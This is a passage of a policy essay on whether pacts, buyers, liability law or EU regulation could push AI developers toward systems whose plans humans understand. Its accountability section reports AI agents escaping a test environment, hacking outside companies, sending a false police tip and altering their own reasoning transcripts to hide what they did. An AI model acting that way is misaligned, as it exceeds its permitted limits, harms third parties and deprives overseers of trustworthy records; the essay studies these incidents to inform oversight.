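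Altman's reply shows that one company's promise can quickly lead its main rival to make a similar one. But the two companies had not signed a common text, and it soon became unclear whether they had promised the same thing. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

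A company might also restrain itself in the hope that others will copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to lead by example also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

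Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

None of these promises is about plans that humans can understand. The closest is Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 for common limits on AI development. Companies would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman endorsed the idea, but no other company had agreed to it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or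 when it would start. His milestone also concerns how well people can monitor AI in general, so a company could reach it and still let a system act on a plan that nobody understood.

### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal for states is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both countries would ban the very rapid progress that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Other countries with major AI programmes or a role in making AI chips would join later.

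Much of the evidence of compliance would come from developers publishing what they did in the data centres where they train leading models, including their designs and training methods. Customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check. By the plan's estimates, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

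Kokotajlo expects computing power to keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the countries might resume racing with ten or a hundred times as much as before. Under Plan A, they would then destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that neither could use the years of restraint to prepare for a faster race. Each could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips, or they could build the new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

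Under Plan A, each country would be able to see whether the other was adopting designs with more latent reasoning. The plan also includes research, using large numbers of AI systems, into AI that people can understand more reliably. It does not require AI systems to act only on plans people understand.

Plan A puts the chance that it or something similar will happen at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Transparency would make the deal easier to check, but it would be hard to win support for because the leading companies would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead, and the United States would give up part of its lead too. The deal also depends on secret projects remaining too small to matter, and better algorithms could let a project with few chips achieve more than Plan A predicts.

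Official reactions to Amodei's much milder proposal were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't require either to restrain its developers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" under current conditions.

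Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In the two-developer game, moving first is dangerous because the rival may go on using opaque AI. He argues that the danger is smaller for the United States, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow too. The argument works less well for a legibility rule, because American companies would keep improving under it and Chinese companies could copy the improvements without adopting the restriction.

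States could also start with a narrower rule. The Los Angeles Times article describes Amodei's scale of possible agreements, which runs from a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, through testing before release and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. A legibility rule that covered only a few systems, such as those that control power grids or weapons, would probably fall near the easier end. A rule for every AI system would be much harder to agree on, because it could affect nearly every business that uses AI.

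### Delay, vetoes and disputed triggers

In the simple game, a player loses nothing by signing a conditional promise, so it has no reason to wait. Real companies might wait for wording that suited their own technology, or hope that a rival would act alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model without asking for anything in return. Its rivals got any benefit from the delay without promising anything. A could discourage B from waiting by making its offer expire after six months. They could also start with a limited promise, such as applying the rule only to changes in relay settings for one year, and extend it if both complied.

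Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, suggest another way for rivals to avoid a long negotiation, in which each developer makes an agreement with a third party instead of with the others. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could require its members to commit to joint pauses. Companies that wanted to belong would then accept the same terms, but the Forum could not bind a company that was willing to leave.

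Within one country, a law could prevent a single company from blocking a limit by refusing to agree to it. In his second essay, Amodei proposes legislation for the leading developers, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

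Companies left out of an agreement may object that its members wrote it to benefit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued in a written response to Amodei's September essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules (quoted in the Los Angeles Times article). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The leading companies could abuse a legibility rule in the same way if they defined an understandable plan as one written with tools that only they had. An independent body could write the definition, though it would need the companies' technical knowledge.

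Companies that agree on a rule may still disagree about whether its trigger has occurred. Pachocki's common limits would rest partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text, or token. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), log perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

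Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total logarithmic error of 120. The error per token would be 1.0 for a company that divides the passage into 120 tokens, but 0.75 for one that divides it into 160.

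Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove that difference. But companies measure their models on different data, and training after the initial stage can make a model more capable without changing the figure. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures. Disputes over a legibility rule would be harder to settle. For example, B might say that the engineers had understood a plan, while A said they had only approved it.

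Alaga and Schuett address disputes over what should trigger a pause with a scheme for pausing work on dangerous AI. If a leading model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They all resume only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

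This scheme gives companies reasons to manipulate the tests. Developers might run them in ways that keep their own models below the danger threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes and that companies pay penalties for breaking the agreement. In the version they find most promising, a single auditor tests every participant's models, tells the others when one fails and decides when work may resume. The grid vendors could use such an auditor too. The auditor might show a random sample of approved plans to engineers from another operator and ask them to predict the main effects, with the pass mark fixed in advance.

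Companies may not want to give one auditor so much power, since a failed test could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett also warn that many legal systems make it hard to force a company to keep a promise, so a developer could pay the penalty and refuse to pause.

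## The case that buyers and courts will reward understandable AI

The careful grid vendor might not need a pact if opaque plans were harder to sell, insure or defend in court. In the two-developer game with D = 2, lost sales, insurance costs and legal claims would have to total more than 3 for a developer to keep the legibility rule whatever its rival does. These losses would also have to fall specifically on opaque AI, not on every system that fails.

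In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that opacity already keeps AI out of some work, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He also hoped that Anthropic could gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Lending is a good test of his argument because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

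### The duty to give reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, and the lender cannot just cite a low score or its own internal standards. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving these reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the Act and the regulation still require lenders to give them.

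A lender can meet this duty with an opaque model if it can work out which factors mattered most. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

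European Union law requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that right in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had refused a customer the contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). Her credit score was good, though, according to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

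The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. In the judgment, CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

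Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. A company can still do that, but it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed hearing. A lender also can't easily escape the duty by buying its scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling, producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

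Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would also entitle a person seriously affected by a decision to an explanation of the decision's main elements and of the part a high-risk AI system played in it. This right covers credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already give the same right. It excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, so it would not help anyone harmed by the grid operator's AI.

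It is unclear when that right takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86, which grants the right, is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those systems appear to be in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect yet.

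### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 15,000 dollars or euros. The lender's AI estimates a 9% chance that she will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 6%. Her debt payments take up 45% of her income, and her credit history goes back two years.

The lender's staff cannot follow the model's calculation, so they change the applicant's details one at a time and rerun the model. The estimate falls to 7% with debt payments at 30% of her income, and to 7.5% with a nine-year credit history. With both changes, it falls to 5%, and the model would approve her.

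In the United States, the lender could send her a notice with two reasons: her debts relative to her income and the length of her credit history. If it used a credit bureau's report, it must also give her the score it relied on and the main factors behind that score. If the notice is missing or inaccurate, she can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But an accurate notice could still mislead her. She might pay off debts until they took 30% of her income, apply again and be refused again, because that change alone would lower the estimate only to 7%.

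She could ask for more in the EU, where the lender could follow the court's suggestion and tell her that the two changes together would have led to approval. She can also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. From 20 November 2026, new EU consumer credit rules give borrowers a specific right to a human review and a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

None of this requires the lender to understand the system's plan. Suppose the AI also chooses the 6% limit, and has set it low because many people it turns down then take a more expensive loan from the lender's sister company. The two reasons for her refusal still accurately describe what separated her from successful applicants, and the lender found them by changing inputs and watching the output. But they don't explain the purpose of the limit, which the loan officers may not know either. The European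 ruling might help her find out, since it covers the principles the lender actually applied, but it concerns the use of her personal data, not the lender's business strategy. A legibility rule would have required the staff to understand the plan before the AI set the limit.

Explanations written after the fact often serve engineers better than the people affected. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* reports that studies of explainable AI in practice found organisations generally put engineering priorities first and largely failed to meet the needs of users and affected communities.

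### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should not need such explanations. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones. She points out that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would amount to the same model, so nobody would need the opaque one. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

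Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition using records of about 10,000 applications for credit secured on people's homes. It asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the accuracy of its opaque and interpretable models differed by less than 1%, within the error expected from sampling, and entered an interpretable one. If that result holds for other lenders, they would lose almost no accuracy by using interpretable models, and even a small risk of lawsuits would be enough to make those models worthwhile.

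Rudin's argument is strongest for data like a credit file, which has a few dozen entries that each mean something on their own. A general-purpose system works with text, images and computer code, and it has to produce a plan rather than a single number like a credit score. No interpretable model of the kind she recommends can yet do the work of a large language model, so her comparison cannot show how much performance frontier developers would lose under a legibility rule.

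The two kinds of system can still work together. A bank could ask a general-purpose AI to design a twelve-question scorecard, have its staff test and approve it, then use only the scorecard to decide on loans. The loan decisions would be understandable even though the AI that designed the scorecard was not. The grid engineers have a harder job because the switching plan changes with every request.

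### Product liability

Companies also have to pay for some of the harm their products cause. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

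The woman who wanted a loan could not use the directive, because a purely financial loss or an act of discrimination is not enough by itself for a claim. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

The directive could matter more to the grid vendor. Suppose its AI carries out a faulty switching plan, and the resulting power surge starts a fire in a family's house. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the family can claim but the grid operator cannot recover its own lost business. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present that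 evidence in an easily understandable form.

If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the family shows that this is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor may rebut either presumption. A plan that engineers understood and approved would do more to help it show that the switching was sound than 20,000 unexplained settings would.

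A vendor might also rebut the presumption with thorough test results for a plan nobody understood, so the directive favours good evidence in general. Its effect on opaque AI will depend on how readily judges decide that a system is too complex for a claimant to prove a defect.

In the United States, claimants usually rely on negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and an injury caused by that failure. At an October discussion reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said such established rules were a starting point. The panellists warned that claims would be harder when several parties had modified an open-source model, or when nobody intended what an agent did. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks liability could restrain AI companies,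 but only if the law changes.

### What buyers and insurers have done

Evidence that buyers want understandable AI comes mostly from what they say. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, trouble explaining AI output was one of the problems AI users reported most often, but not one of the risks they most often worked to reduce. In a 2022 German experiment by Pascal König and colleagues, more than a thousand people chose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. They were willing to pay something for explanations, but they were not spending their own money. A personal assistant that explains itself is also very different from a grid system whose plan engineers can check.

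There is no good evidence yet that a large customer has paid more for an AI system because people could understand its plans. Anthropic has invested in Ember, a tool for examining and changing what a model represents internally. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* takes this as a hint that Anthropic cannot achieve interpretability with only its own staff. The investment shows that a developer expects the work to be useful, but it isn't evidence that customers will pay for it.

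Governments' purchasing terms are better evidence of what they want than a survey, because they put their preferences into contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as usage policies and model cards, which describe a model and its limits. Model contract clauses for public buyers in the EU, updated in March 2025, go further and require the supplier of a high-risk system to help explain individual decisions. However, the clauses are voluntary and concern explanations given after a decision has been made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies give priority to interpretable AI when they buy. If they did, a developer could weigh the contracts it expected to win against what it would lose by limiting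 its AI to plans humans can understand.

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer policies that excluded AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. One underwriter told the newspaper that AI output was too much of a black box to insure.

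These exclusions don't yet favour vendors whose AI makes plans humans can understand. A clause that excludes all generative AI leaves those vendors as exposed as their rivals. To reward understandable plans, an insurer would have to charge these vendors less or offer them cover that it refuses their rivals.

Other insurers have found a way to cover opaque systems. A policy that the Canadian company Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025 can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. An insurer can measure that drop without understanding the answers. This method suits small, frequent errors, which soon provide enough data to set a price. Blackouts across several countries are rare, so an insurer would have few past failures to count and more reason to examine the plans themselves. The October panel discussed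 making insurance compulsory for catastrophic AI risks, on the model of an American law for nuclear power. Insurers could then require legible plans before selling developers the cover they had to buy.

### Accountability after an accident

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when overseers cannot monitor it. They begin with agents that did harm without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies.

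After such an incident, investigators need to find out what the agents did and why, so that the right company answers for it and developers can prevent a repeat. The agents' chains of thought are an important source of that evidence. According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*, O'Keefe and Winter think monitorability is declining while capabilities advance very quickly. They credit the leading companies with trying to preserve it, and the Frontier Model Forum with publishing recommendations. But they want companies to agree more formally on a minimum level of monitorability, and to advance capabilities only if monitoring stays intact. They also think more aggressive policies may be necessary.

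The Hugging Face investigation supports their view of the evidence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI claims in its report that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

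Written reasoning was also imperfect evidence. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not rule out more skilful changes it had missed. Henry wants developers to examine a model's internal activity as well, but accepts that the tools for this are still at an early stage.

O'Keefe and Winter's argument supports a minimum standard of readable reasoning, but it applies only partly to a legibility rule. The rule requires someone to understand the plan before the system acts, while investigators can use a record that nobody understood at the time. A legible plan would still give investigators something to compare with what the system did. O'Keefe and Winter's proposal also depends on agreement among companies or on new policy, so they do not expect the market to preserve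 readable reasoning on its own.

### Records as evidence against their owner

A company that keeps readable records may be creating evidence for the people who sue it. If the grid vendor's planner wrote that a relay might fail, and the engineers approved the plan anyway, the family whose house burned down would show the court that warning. A rival whose planner left no readable records might truthfully reply that it had no warning. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, suspects that this legal risk influenced the design of Astra, since a company that does not know its model's reasoning has nothing to disclose. He acknowledges that he is speculating and offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives.

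Ignorance protects companies in some cases. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* cites an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape criminal liability if nobody can prove the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. Civil claims can also fail for lack of a record. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of the Berkman Klein Center points out that liability is hard to assign when an agent divides a task among thousands of other agents, because nobody can easily reconstruct their decisions.

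Records can nevertheless pay for themselves by preventing accidents. Suppose each accident leads to a claim for €10 million. A vendor without readable records has ten accidents and loses 30% of the claims, at an expected cost of €30 million. With records, it loses 60% of the claims but catches enough problems early to have only four accidents, at an expected cost of €24 million. Because the records double its chance of losing each claim, they save money only if they prevent more than half of the accidents. If courts held missing records against the vendor, so that it lost 60% of claims either way, ten accidents without records would cost €60 million, and any reduction in accidents would save money.

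Some lawyers want courts to move in that direction. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts would put responsibility in the wrong place if they let a developer deny negligence because the exact way its agent caused an injury was too novel or obscure to predict. Weinstock and his colleagues would treat some AI systems as English law once treated dangerous dogs, whose owners had to answer for them. Under such a rule, a victim would have less need to reconstruct the system's reasoning, and a developer would benefit less from not knowing it.

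Legislators could also require companies to keep records. State AI laws in the US already require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but if its model reasoned entirely in numbers, there was no written reasoning to preserve.

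The EU's directive has a similar gap. A court can order a vendor to disclose evidence it holds and to compile new documents from that evidence, but not to produce reasoning that its model never wrote. The family would then have to show that a defect was likely and ask the court to presume one because the system was too complex.

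## The case that one large market could set the rule for everyone

The European Union could restrain AI developers without persuading any of them to sign a pact. It could require every AI system sold in Europe to act only on plans that people can understand, and any company that wanted to sell there would have to comply. If it cost too much to maintain a second version without that limit for the rest of the world, the company would sell the European version everywhere.

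Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), she argues that the EU spreads its rules without other countries' cooperation, and that markets and other states can do little to stop it. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she distinguishes a de facto effect, in which firms follow European rules in countries that don't require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Firms that already comply sometimes lobby their home governments to adopt similar rules.

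If a grid vendor sold its legible planner in Texas even though Texas law didn't require legibility, the effect would be de facto. If Texas passed its own legibility rule, the effect would be de jure, and the rule would also bind vendors with no European customers.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford thinks a jurisdiction can set rules for the world only if five conditions hold. It needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to write strict rules. The people or firms it regulates must be unable to move out of its reach, and companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to follow different rules in different places.

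The EU easily meets the first condition. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of spending on AI. A leading developer would give up a lot of money by leaving Europe.

The capacity to regulate is more doubtful. The Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for those models. They praised the office's staff but said there were too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and warned that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. A legibility rule would add harder work, since officials would have to tell whether a grid's engineers had understood a plan or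 merely approved it.

Europe has often had the political will to adopt strict rules. Bradford attributes this partly to its greater readiness to act before a risk is certain, and partly to the EU's use of common rules to build a single market. But the EU recently postponed some of its main AI rules, so it may not want to add a demanding new one.

Whether the fourth condition holds depends on what the rule covers. A European power grid cannot move to avoid European law, and most consumers cannot in practice, but AI research can. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act applied directly to research and development.

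### One version or two

The fifth condition probably decides whether a legibility rule would spread. Suppose the grid vendor sells an opaque planner that earns €30 million a year in the EU and €70 million elsewhere, and the EU then adopts a legibility rule. The vendor can sell a legible planner everywhere, sell it only in the EU and keep selling the opaque one elsewhere, or leave the EU. Selling both versions costs an extra €F million a year.

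| The vendor's choice | Legible version earns 10% less | Legible version earns 40% less |
|---|---|---|
| Legible everywhere | €90 million | €60 million |
| Legible in the EU, opaque elsewhere | €97 million − F | €88 million − F |
| Leave the EU | €70 million | €70 million |

If the legible version earns 10% less, the vendor sells it everywhere when F is more than 7. If it earns 40% less, the vendor never sells it everywhere, because it would make more by leaving Europe. With these figures, the rule can spread only if legibility reduces earnings by less than 30%, which is the EU's share of the vendor's earnings.

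The legible version may also reduce earnings more outside Europe, where the vendor would compete with companies selling opaque planners. If it earned 10% less in the EU but 20% less elsewhere, F would have to be more than 14. But some foreign buyers treat European compliance as a sign of quality. Siegmann and Anderljung say the EU's CE mark for product safety has this effect in Australia and New Zealand.

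F depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A rule on how models reason could make F very large, because a developer that wanted readable reasoning in Europe and more latent reasoning elsewhere might have to train and maintain two leading models. It could reduce the cost by training a smaller, readable model for European customers on its opaque model's answers.

A rule about plans is much easier to confine to one region than a rule requiring readable reasoning. The vendor could supply the same model to every customer, with software that asked engineers to approve each plan on EU grids and skipped that step elsewhere, at almost no cost. A European rule requiring readable reasoning might therefore spread further, although it would do less to ensure that anyone understood the plans.

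Developers might still choose one version to protect their reputations, since customers elsewhere could object to receiving less protection than Europeans. They could also agree to offer one version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung think this is easier when a few firms dominate a market, because none then falls behind the others. They point to the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech online, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. The chairs of the AI safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its strictest duties, so such coordination is at least conceivable.

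### Opaque AI inside the laboratory

A developer could sell a legible model in every country and still use an opaque one for its own research. Control over access to European customers gives the EU little power over a model the developer never sells. According to a recital in the AI Act, a passage that helps courts interpret the law, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely internally if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A developer might rely on this recital if it used an opaque model only to design later models.

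The safety code goes somewhat further. Its signatories agree to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to tell the AI Office how they have used the model to develop others. But it is unclear whether these promises cover a model that a company never intends to put on the market. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about AI taking over AI research, which is the use the Brussels effect is least likely to reach.

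### What European law requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The grid planner would probably qualify. Its vendor would have to document the system, make it record events automatically, and make it transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output. The vendor would also have to design it so that people could oversee, override and stop it.

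These people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations. The grid engineers might know how often the planner fails and which faults it tends to miss without knowing why today's plan should work. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, which comes closest to a legibility rule because the planner's output is a plan. A regulator could decide that nobody can correctly interpret 20,000 settings, or could be more lenient and accept a two-page summary.

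The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. All their providers must keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its safety and security chapter, which mentions chains of thought several times:

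- Providers must give independent evaluators free access to the chains of thought of their most capable models, "if available". There is an exception for models shown to be about as safe as an earlier one.
- Methods for making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent appear in a list of possible safeguards, but the Code does not make them compulsory.
- Providers must tell the AI Office about developments that change the risks. One of the Code's examples is a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans".

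Neither the Act nor this chapter requires a model to reason in readable text, or people to understand an AI system's plan before the system acts on it. The duty to show evaluators a model's chains of thought does not apply if the model writes none.

The Code could still discourage opaque reasoning indirectly. Providers must explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and what would make that explanation fail. If a developer argued that its model was safe because monitors could read the model's reasoning, it would have to update its report if that reasoning became unreadable. It would also have to restrict or withdraw the model if the risks were no longer acceptable. But the developer could avoid this by relying on other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour.

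### The 2022 forecast and later events

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of it would probably lead companies to follow EU rules outside the EU and other governments to adopt similar rules. They thought large American companies were especially likely to apply the rules for high-risk AI worldwide, in products such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They expected less effect on credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

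They also thought that duties to keep records, manage risks and explain how a system works were among the most likely to spread. They cited the Commission's estimate that the proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing high-risk systems, and a background study's estimate of up to 17%. A legibility rule could cost more if nobody could explain the best plans.

It is too early to test most of this forecast, because the Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists individually, such as electricity supply. According to the National Law Review, AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

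The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so there is more evidence about them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but any of them that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must still obey the Act.

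These signatures are some evidence for a Brussels effect, because a company that sells one model worldwide cannot easily assess its risks for Europeans alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might indicate which norms would shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it may have changed their behaviour less than the signatures suggest.

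Enforcement could be a better test. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). These powers could make companies take their existing duties more seriously, but the Commission cannot use them to impose a legibility rule, because the Act does not contain one.

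Developers have also kept some products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta chose not to offer EU users models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple postponed the European launch of Apple Intelligence features that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Neither decision concerned legibility, but both show that companies can treat Europe as a separate market when they dislike its rules, instead of changing what they sell everywhere.

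### California and New York

American states may be better placed to regulate what happens inside laboratories. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. Several of the leading developers are based in California, so the state can regulate research that never leads to a product sold in Europe.

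New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law in many respects, an example of de jure influence between states. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that Californian AI rules might eventually influence federal law in the same way. New York's version is stricter in some ways. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

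Neither state requires readable reasoning or understandable plans. If either did, developers might find it harder to limit their compliance to that state than to Europe, because they rarely offer different models in different American states. They could still offer plan approval as a setting visible only to customers in California. They could also move some of their research elsewhere, though this would be expensive.

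Federal law may stop the states from going much further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, but Congress could override them with a single, weaker national standard, which would remove the states' influence.

### Retaliation and compliance on paper

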